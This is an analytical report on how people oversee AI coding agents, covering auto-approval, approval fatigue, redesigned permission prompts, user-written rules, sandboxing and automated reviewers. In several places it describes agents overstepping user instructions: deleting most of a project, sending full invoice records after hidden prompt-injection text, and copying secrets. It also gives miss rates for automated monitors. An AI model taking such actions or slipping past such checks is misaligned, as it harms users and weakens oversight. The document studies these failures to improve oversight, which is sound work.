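If prompts are too vague, trust and time pressure may make little difference. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is developers' slang for letting an agent act without prompts. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the others described possible attacks or weaknesses.

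The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, auto-approval was on, so there was no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and six reports fell into both groups. For instance, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Even a developer who read every word of that prompt would have to open the script to know what they were approving.

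Zhong and colleagues believe that people turn on auto-approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, although a public complaint about lost files may not show why someone changed a setting. In one case, a user switched off a protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. He seems to have switched it off because it blocked the task, which needn't mean that he trusted the agent in general.

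The software surrounding the model was a factor in 218 reports and the model itself in 168, so users' review was the least common of the three factors. This supports the case for holding designers responsible, but the sample is biased towards that conclusion. More than two thirds of the reports came from GitHub, where people report software faults to developers and have little reason to report their own carelessness. The sample probably also misses secret thefts, because victims can't report what they never notice. Only 21 reports involved prompt injection.

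The 80 reports also can't show how much auto-approval adds to the danger. They make up 28% of the total, while Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If all tools resembled Claude Code, one would expect roughly 28% even if auto-approval made no difference. But the two figures cover different products and periods, and many people who reported damage may not have mentioned their settings. To measure the risk, researchers would need to count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

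### What usage records add

In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how people used Claude Code, taken from usage records rather than users' memories. According to Blockchain News, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% by about their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

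Experienced users may have switched from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This can be better than answering prompts, since someone who follows the whole task may notice a problem that no single request reveals. Part of the increase in interruptions may also come from users turning off prompts, because they then have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they could otherwise have rejected.

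The Decoder was less impressed by the increase, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Their interruptions may also have little to do with security. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer watching for misunderstandings could easily miss a compromised agent that does the job properly but also copies a password.

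The rise in auto-approval doesn't prove that trust grew. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some users may have changed this setting to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who reached 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

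Anthropic published more figures in August, when making the case for auto mode. Users who approved almost every permission prompt rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting a task. They were evidently willing to disagree with Claude when they could judge what it showed them. But the gap between these rates overstates how much more carefully they reviewed plans, because a plan can be harmless and still not suit the user, while most prompts are probably routine.

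Changes to settings are better evidence that people wanted fewer interruptions. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic blames approval fatigue and concedes that the safer alternative, isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, takes a lot of maintenance. A developer who switches off the prompts is still making a choice, but may therefore be choosing the least inconvenient of several poor options.

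### What linked records would show

Altogether, the evidence fits habit and pressure better than blind trust, though trust clearly contributes. It remains indirect, because none of these studies measured the same person's trust, workload and approvals together. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that people skip these shares of the prompts they see:

| Developers | Quiet day | Deadline day | Days with a deadline | Prompts skipped overall |
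|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the agent | 40% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Distrust the agent | 20% | 80% | 80% | 68% |

Under similar deadline pressure, developers who distrust the agent are more careful than those who trust it. They skip more prompts overall because they have more deadlines, perhaps because their employers make them use the agent to save time. A survey that compared only trust and checking would show that distrustful developers check less, and its readers might conclude that distrust makes people careless.

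Researchers could avoid this mistake by linking survey answers to usage records. Anthropic has already analysed records of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. With consent, researchers could ask a few hundred of these users each week how much they trusted the agent and how pressed for time they were. They could then compare the answers with how long each prompt stayed on the screen, what people rejected and which settings they changed.

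If trust is the main cause, a developer should check less in the weeks after his trust rises, even when his workload stays the same. If pressure is the main cause, his checking should drop before a deadline and recover afterwards, with little change in trust. If habituation is the main cause, he should spend less time on each prompt as the number of similar prompts grows, however much he trusts the agent and however busy he is. The same records could show whether developers became more careful after hearing about an incident, which Wu and colleagues couldn't determine.

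How long a prompt stays on the screen is an imperfect measure of attention, because the person may have stepped away. Rules that approve commands automatically also remove prompts from the record, so researchers would have to count the actions that people never saw. A vendor that sells an alternative to prompts has an interest in showing that people ignore them, so outside researchers should be free to analyse the data and publish their findings. Employees would also need a guarantee that their managers couldn't see the results, or those under the most pressure might refuse to take part.

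## Whether training, warnings or redesigned prompts change what users approve

An employer whose staff approve requests without reading them can try training them or changing what they see. If an hour's training reliably taught people to catch harmful requests, a clerk who approved one after taking it would have little excuse, and neither would an employer who had never offered it. If a clearer prompt prevented most harmful approvals at little cost, a vendor that kept the vague one would be harder to excuse. The large trials of training concern phishing emails, so they are better evidence about how well people learn to be careful than about agents.

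### Lessons after a mistake

Many organisations send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied eight monthly rounds of these emails, sent in 2023 to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. The hospital assigned employees at random to five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got a page to read or a set of questions, with either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

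The groups with lessons clicked less often, but only by 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten emails in the study, the control group clicked on about 13.8% and the others on about 12.0%. The choice of email mattered far more:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no lesson | Clicked, four groups with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| A problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| A traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
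| A change in holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The average may understate what a lesson does for someone who sees it, because only people who click get one. But teaching only those people is also a weakness of the method. About 56% of employees clicked at least once during the study, and hundreds avoided seven emails before falling for the eighth. People who did reach a lesson finished it only 24% of the time, and more than half of all visits ended within ten seconds.

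People who finished a set of training questions had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who received the questions but did not finish them. Those who finished may simply have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a page of reading instead showed no similar benefit. However, the questions took more effort to finish, so the employees who finished them may have been the most diligent. Average click rates were also almost identical when everyone assigned to each lesson is counted, at about 12.0% for the questions and 12.1% for the page.

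The hospital's mandatory annual security course did no better. Employees who had finished it within the past month were about as likely to click as those who had finished it more than a year before.

An earlier and longer trial found that lessons made employees slightly more likely to click on simulated phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight such emails. Half the employees saw a lesson if they took a dangerous step such as typing in a password. That half clicked on 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), while the other half clicked on 5.2% (3,087 clicks).

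A false sense of safety may explain the difference. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the people who remembered the lesson said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some participants in the nine-job experiment with compromised agents reacted to alerts in the same way. But only 151 employees completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

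*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 192,840 imitation phishing emails that a university sent to 19,341 employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Much of that gap comes from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences and for earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and the lesson that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the data can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson used an emotional appeal or urged people to report suspicious emails, which suggests that some lessons are better than others.

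*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a 12-month programme of imitation emails with immediate feedback. The share of employees who fell for them dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Comparing the workforce with its own January result is risky because the choice of email can also change the rate. In the hospital study, replacing the holiday email with the login email would have produced a much larger fall without teaching anybody anything. The 12-month programme's lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when about a quarter of employees were on leave in any given week.

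In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested which part of training with imitation phishing emails helps. They sent three such emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a partner company. A message warning of consequences for failing again worked at least as well as a lesson, so the benefit seems to come from being reminded that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the lessons, and even the most susceptible employees said the lessons contained nothing new. Requiring the most susceptible employees to take the training brought no significant improvement, and neither did offering rewards.

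A clerk's training certificate is therefore weak evidence that she was to blame for approving a bad request. If people mostly know the advice already and lapse because their attention is elsewhere, the certificate doesn't show that she could have caught the request that morning. Phishing lessons also fit her case poorly, because the request came from her own assistant. This doesn't excuse someone who ignored a specific instruction, such as never to send the customer list outside the firm. Such an instruction can teach staff a rule they don't know, which another reminder to be careful doesn't do.

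### Reporting suspicious emails

Employees in the 15-month company trial were much more useful when the company asked them to report suspicious emails. The company added a reporting button to their email program, and 4,260 employees used it at least once. Reporting stayed steady throughout the trial, and employees who received thanks or confirmation for a correct report later reported more.

Employees reported only 7.6% to 22% of the imitation phishing emails, depending on their kind of work. But when many people receive the same email, the company needs just one of them to report it. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a phishing email reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it.

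About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and at least 30% within half an hour. If people report independently, the chance of at least one report within five minutes is:

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% with 8 reports

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93% with 25 reports

Within half an hour it is at least 94%. The company could then remove the email from everyone else's inbox.

False alarms were manageable. About 68% of reports were correct, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct, and software dealt with most of the rest. Staff had to examine only about 1.5 reports a day from more than 21,000 employees. In the last five months, the reports identified 252 real phishing campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails.

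Reporting an attack protects later targets better than the first one. If a colleague had reported the supplier's email ten minutes earlier, the clerk's firm might have removed it before her assistant read it. But if she was the only recipient, nobody else could have warned her. The same hidden text may reach hundreds of a vendor's customers, so a button for reporting an odd permission prompt could let one suspicious user protect the others, if the vendor read the reports and acted on them.

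### Warnings on emails, phones and browsers

The same company trial also tested warnings, which makes it unusually good evidence for comparing a change in people with a change in what they see. Lain and colleagues put a short warning above the imitation emails for a third of the employees and a detailed one for another third. The rest saw no warning. The click rates below follow from their counts, and each comparison averages over the other:

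| What employees received | Emails they clicked on |
|---|---|
| No lesson after a mistake | 5.2% |
| Lesson after a mistake | 6.1% |
| No warning | 10.1% |
| Short warning | 3.6% |
| Detailed warning | 3.3% |

Warnings cut clicks by about two thirds, while lessons increased them by about a sixth. The employees and emails were similar in every group, and people acted on a warning when they had one, so it is hard to argue that they didn't care about security. Listing the reasons for suspicion made no significant difference, so designers can't assume that more explanation will always help.

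The warnings had an advantage over most real ones because they appeared only on the imitation emails, never on harmless messages that looked suspicious. An employee who noticed the pattern could avoid every test without examining the emails. Each employee also saw at most eight warnings in 15 months, whereas a permission prompt may appear dozens of times a day, nearly always for a harmless action.

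Earlier research on phones and browsers, several studies of which Salerno and colleagues summarise, suggested that people's reactions to a message depend on its design and frequency. Work on Android, including a 2012 paper by Felt and colleagues, found that people gave permission requests limited attention and had a limited understanding of them. In 2013 Akhawe and Felt published a large field study of browser warnings, part of a body of research showing that presentation affects how people respond. People don't ignore all warnings equally, so a vendor can't defend a particular prompt by saying that nobody reads prompts.

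Vance, Anderson and colleagues used brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments to study how people respond to seeing the same security warning repeatedly. Their 2018 paper supports the idea that habituation reduces attention, so inattention to the fiftieth prompt is weaker evidence that a user is careless than inattention to the first. Vendors and employers can also change the number of prompts, which users usually can't.

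Smartphones have also largely moved from asking for permissions at installation to asking when an app first needs something. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain that asking at installation assumes an app's needs are known in advance. Asking at first use works because most apps need only a few things. Neither approach suits an agent well, because it may work out what it needs as it goes along and need many pieces of data for one task.

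Their alternative is a model that learns a user's preferences about sharing data and answers prompts on her behalf. Using 205 people's answers to imagined situations, it predicted their choices correctly 85.1% of the time. That could spare people many prompts, but about one prediction in seven was wrong, and even an accurate model would approve harmful requests if the user usually does.

### A prompt that shows the combined consequence

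An agent's request can look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file has an ordinary name and the agent has permission to send email. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

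One experiment tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each person answered 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
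| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt quoted the user's original instruction and stated that the attachment came from full invoice records and would go to the auditor. It highlighted the earlier steps that supported this statement and let people inspect them. It did not label the request as a rule violation, so people still had to decide whether it was one.

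Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the first prompt to 24.2% with the last. People also rejected more harmless requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%, so some of the improvement may have come from general suspicion. As a rough estimate from the bell-curve model used earlier for suspicion scores, this extra strictness alone would have reduced unsafe approvals to about 43%. The larger fall suggests that the information also helped people recognise harmful requests. Their scores on questions about what was happening rose too, from 57.1% to 81.7%.

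The comparison with the short description may still overstate the new prompt's benefit. Participants reviewed requests for an invented user, and the first two prompts didn't display that user's instruction. Someone who had told her own agent to send only summary totals might remember doing so, though she still couldn't tell from the short description that the file contained full records.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, and fell another 8.3 points when the prompt arranged the same facts around the consequence. The second drop is much less certain. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the new prompt, a difference of ten decisions. With only 20 people per prompt, a few unusually trusting participants could produce a gap that large.

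After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the new arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. Their statistical model gives a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). An experiment would need about 76 people per prompt to reliably detect a real difference of 8.3 points, and more if each person's answers resemble one another. The evidence that the new arrangement saves time is slightly better. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, although both took much longer than the short description and felt more demanding.

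The new prompt did no better than the log when a violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with either one. The prompt's one sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files. The numbers are small, but users most need help in these cases.

In the experiment, every statement about a consequence was correct. A real product needs software that works out the consequence, and Hossain and colleagues' version detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) in a separate test. Suppose that users approve 24.2% of harmful requests when it succeeds and 55% when it fails. They would then approve about 28% overall:

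0.892 × 24.2% + 0.108 × 55% ≈ 27.5%

The true figure could be higher if people learn to rely on the statement and stop looking for anything it leaves out.

The same software worked better when it blocked actions itself. One agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 attacks without blocking and in 6 with it, and another went from 58 to 7. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did, and the software caught fewer violations when the researchers adapted their attacks to evade it. But blocking achieved a larger reduction than any of the prompts without relying on users' attention, which supports criticism of designers who rely on prompts alone.

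### Half the requests were harmful

Attacks on a real office assistant are probably rare, whereas every second request in the experiment was harmful. To see why this matters, suppose that users answer 100,000 requests and that 100 of them are harmful. If people made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, and the median times were typical, the results would be:

| | Short description | Combined consequence |
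|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55 | 24 |
| Harmless requests rejected | about 8,300 | about 14,200 |
| Time spent deciding | about 450 hours | about 920 hours |

The new prompt would stop 31 more attacks, but it would also add about 5,800 pointless rejections and 470 hours. That is roughly 190 rejections and 15 hours for each extra attack stopped, which is worthwhile if the attack would have emptied customers' bank accounts, but not if it would have added $10 to a taxi fare.

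People's error rates would change, though. Someone who rejects one harmless request in seven and never encounters an attack will soon become more willing to approve. Research on baggage scans and mammograms found that people demand much more evidence of a problem when problems are rare. Unsafe approvals would therefore probably rise with both prompts, and nobody knows whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

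Twelve requests are also too few to show habituation. The new prompt might hold people's attention longer than a standard box because it describes something different each time, or users might learn within a week to skip the statement and look for the Approve button. The experiment shows that people can use the information when they have a reason to look for trouble, but it gives a poor estimate of how many attacks they would stop after months of harmless requests.

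### Narrower permissions

Another approach is to change what an approval covers, so that one careless click does less damage. Many agents offer only "Allow once" and "Always allow" for a tool. A user who is tired of prompts may choose "Always allow" for a file search in her sales folder and unknowingly allow searches of every folder on her computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers limited permissions, such as searching only within the sales folder or sending certain files to one recipient. ConLeash lets the agent continue within those limits and asks the user again when the agent tries to cross them.

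In records of 50 real sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of 291 attempts to cross a limit (95.5%). Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and an ordinary system. They chose limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones in the ordinary system, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

That is good evidence that people will accept narrower choices when a product offers them, but weaker evidence that they were safer, because the 3.5 figure is a count of the permissions people granted, not the attacks they let through. People granted more standing permissions with ConLeash, and several narrow permissions can still add up to a lot of access. The clerk would have benefited from a rule that let her assistant send invoices without asking only when they went to known suppliers. A new address would then have triggered one of her few prompts, although she could still have approved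 it.

The study undermines one defence a vendor may offer for broad permissions, that its users accepted the risk by choosing "Always allow". If most of them would have chosen a limit when they had the option, their choice shows how few options they had more than how much risk they wanted.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Letting users set their own rules in advance should in theory help even more, but it had the opposite effect when Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested it with 113 people who didn't work in software. It was expected to help because users can decide when no task is waiting, and the software can then apply their decision every time.

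Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a requested ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

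| | Approved each action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unnecessary actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The difference between people who wrote rules and the group with the model was less certain. Writing rules didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

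People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the task. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at a prompt, and rules automatically allowed only 15. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two unnecessary actions without interfering with any task. They couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

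It is unclear why these people approved so much when asked. Those who most objected to an action may have chosen "never", which would leave more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that can't explain the overall result, because the 40% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already made the dangerous decisions, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

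The group with the model saw only ten prompts instead of 18, and these included every unnecessary action, yet the group blocked slightly less than people who saw all 18. This counts against the idea that showing fewer prompts is enough to make people read each one more carefully. It doesn't refute approval fatigue, since 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anybody.

Some of the seven actions were hardly harmful. People almost always approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, people who wrote rules still approved 61% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 32% for people who decided on each action. Late in the study, Yan also added people only to the group that wrote rules, which weakened the random assignment. The result was similar among the original participants, but only 16 of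 them had written rules. The study involved no attacker, and nobody could lose real money or data.

A vendor that offers such rules could argue that its users now have control and should answer for the result. Yan's participants would probably have agreed, because all three groups reported high control, including the one that blocked least. But a user who chooses "ask" has only agreed to decide later, so her responsibility still depends on what information the prompt she then sees contains. A rule against ever sending the customer list outside the firm would have stopped the theft even if the clerk had noticed nothing. People in the experiment chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules, so a vendor or employer that wants that protection can't count on users to set it up.

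## How to design oversight around limited attention

An employer that can't count on its staff to write protective rules can still decide which requests they have to answer. If attention works like the compliance budget that Beautement and colleagues described, the employer should direct their attention to the requests where it prevents the most harm.

### How much a reviewer can stop

Let r be the share of harmful actions that a system sends to a person, and let h(n) be the chance that the person rejects a harmful one when n requests arrive each day. If all other actions go ahead, the chance of stopping a harmful action is:

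r × h(n)

A system that asks about everything has an r of 1, but it also has the largest possible n, and people tend to catch less as n grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sends its user 300 approval requests a day and she rejects 10% of the harmful ones. Her employer adds a filter that shows her only the five riskiest requests each day. Those five include 80% of the harmful requests, and she now reads carefully enough to reject 60% of the harmful ones she sees.

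| | Ask about everything | Ask about the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day (n) | 300 | 5 |
| Harmful actions sent to her (r) | 100% | 80% |
| Harmful requests she rejects (h) | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful actions stopped (r × h) | 10% | 48% |

The filter lets one harmful action in five go ahead without asking anybody, yet she stops almost five times as many. Setting the two results equal gives the point at which the filter stops being worthwhile:

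r × 0.6 = 0.10, so r ≈ 0.17

A filter that overlooked 83% of harmful actions would still do as well as asking about everything.

Suppose also that one request in 10,000 is an attack, or one every 33 working days at 300 requests a day. A user who sees every request and rejects 10% of attacks would stop one about every 17 months. With the filter, she would see an attack every 42 working days, and attacks would make up 0.5% of the requests she sees instead of 0.01%. Attacks would still be rarer than the targets in most of the baggage-search experiments, so 60% is probably optimistic.

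The example also assumes that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. Yan's participants didn't, but they answered at most 18 prompts. Anthropic tested longer sessions in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

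Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also weren't risking their own code. But the prompt was accurate, unlike the ones in GhostApproval, and most people approved it even when they were fresh.

With these rates in place of the invented ones, asking about every action stops 5% of harmful actions, and a filter with an r of 0.8 stops about 14%. The filter is still better, as it would be for any r above 0.29. But even with the filter, about six out of seven harmful actions would get through, so cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. The remaining prompts have to show people more, as Hossain and colleagues' did, or something other than a person has to do most of the blocking.

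### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the trade-off between asking too little and asking too much. A program scored 125 actions for risk, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and sent those above a threshold to an imaginary reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until reaching a capacity, C, then lost two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%:

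chance of catching = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − C)), once requests exceed C

With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then looked for the share of requests that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of requests to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
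|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan modelled reviewers rather than testing real ones, and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. A fresh reviewer in the simulation is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. The scoring program was also weak, and could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly every safe one. The percentages therefore aren't predictions, but an employer that had measured its own staff's h(n) could use the simulation to choose a threshold.

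The employer would first have to decide what counts as risky. Turan had an AI model label the same actions three times, playing a different role each time. The model labeled 45 actions safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Human reviewers may disagree more or less than the model's roles did.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites some experimental support from 2025 for sending people only selected cases. With false alarms held at 1%, this improved detection by about 15% over having them review everything. But 1% of a million harmless actions is 10,000 false alarms, so even a good filter can overwhelm reviewers.

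Grouping related actions into a single review also reduces interruptions and can reveal a pattern that separate prompts would hide. This works for edits to a document, but the clerk can't usefully review a batch of emails after the assistant has sent them.

### Limits on what the agent can do

A limit on access uses none of the clerk's attention. If her assistant can't open the customer list, it can't send the list to anyone, however tired she is. But the limits make the assistant less convenient, and someone has to update them as her job changes.

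Researchers haven't yet found a way to avoid that problem. Michael and Roesner checked 21 permission systems for three qualities: little effort for users, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Each system had at least one, but none fully achieved all three. The commercial agents they tested tended to either prompt users often or rely on an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

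Limits on an agent's access can work together with automated review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate AI reviewer that can answer requests from Codex, the company's programming agent, to go beyond its permitted area, while the limits on files and network access stay the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment.

Auto mode's reviewer is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This is better protection than another prompt, although it still depends on a model identifying these actions correctly.

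### Actions that can be undone

A mistaken approval matters less if someone can reverse it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with no network connection, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A separate AI model compares that record with the user's task. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer.

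This helps with commands whose text doesn't reveal what they do, like the set-up scripts in Zhong and colleagues' reports. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a project's own tools did hidden damage, and on matching tasks with harmless tools:

| | Damage done | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – |
| AI reviewer without the record of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
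| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the record, the reviewer prevented much of the damage only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. Claude Code's auto mode failed to prevent damage in 62.7% of these tasks, but the researchers ran it with other companies' models, so that figure doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

Caper typically took 3.2 seconds to make a decision, and running an allowed command in the isolated workspace added about half a second. It cost about two cents a task. A larger drawback is that nobody can recall data once it has left the workspace, so Caper has to keep the network off. Caper also observes a command only once, and the tests didn't include attackers who had adapted to it.

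The clerk's assistant has to send real emails, so it can't work entirely inside such a workspace. It could wait half an hour before sending any file to a new recipient, which would give her or a colleague time to notice a mistake. Urgent documents would arrive late, and the delay wouldn't help if nobody checked the email again before it went out.

### Automated review of routine requests

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it later put the figure at 97%. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit project files without review, and a separate model checks most other actions. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one re-examines what was flagged.

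Anthropic published error rates for the complete process:

| What Anthropic tested | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

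These rates suggest that the five requests a day in the invented example are achievable. The fast check alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, which would be about 25 out of 300 a day. Both checks together would flag about one a day. In practice, auto mode rarely asks the user. It blocks the action, and the agent usually finds another way.

Anthropic later ran auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment with testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), and the block rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked auto mode with artificial cases. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

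Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because another AI model graded the harm and users chose the mode themselves, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

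*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested the early version on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a far higher miss rate. Willison (2026) welcomed the later results on prompt injection but wanted "more independent confirmation". That seems reasonable, because the system has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

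### Looking after the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the number of requests is only part of the problem. An agent's user is trying to finish her own work while judging steps that arrive faster than she can follow. They summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer" and, like Bainbridge, expect automation to erode the skills she needs to judge those steps.

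They also warn of a feedback loop, though they don't claim anyone has observed it. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and many of those users are tired, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired people accept, such as short, confident summaries.

Some of their proposals make people think before they answer. A reviewer might record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change her mind. Both take time, and early evidence suggests users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so these steps suit a few serious decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

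Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Scheduled breaks work even if a reviewer doesn't realise she is tired. The European Union already allows airport baggage screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time.

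Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes through. The clerk wants her inbox empty, so she has a reason to click Approve that a colleague in another department wouldn't have. But a separate reviewer costs money and may not know whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a new supplier.

Sharing one reviewer among many people raises n again. If 20 clerks each generate the five risky requests a day from the earlier example, one reviewer would see 100 a day. She would meet an attack about every two days instead of every two months, which should keep her alert, but she would also have 20 times as many requests to read. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

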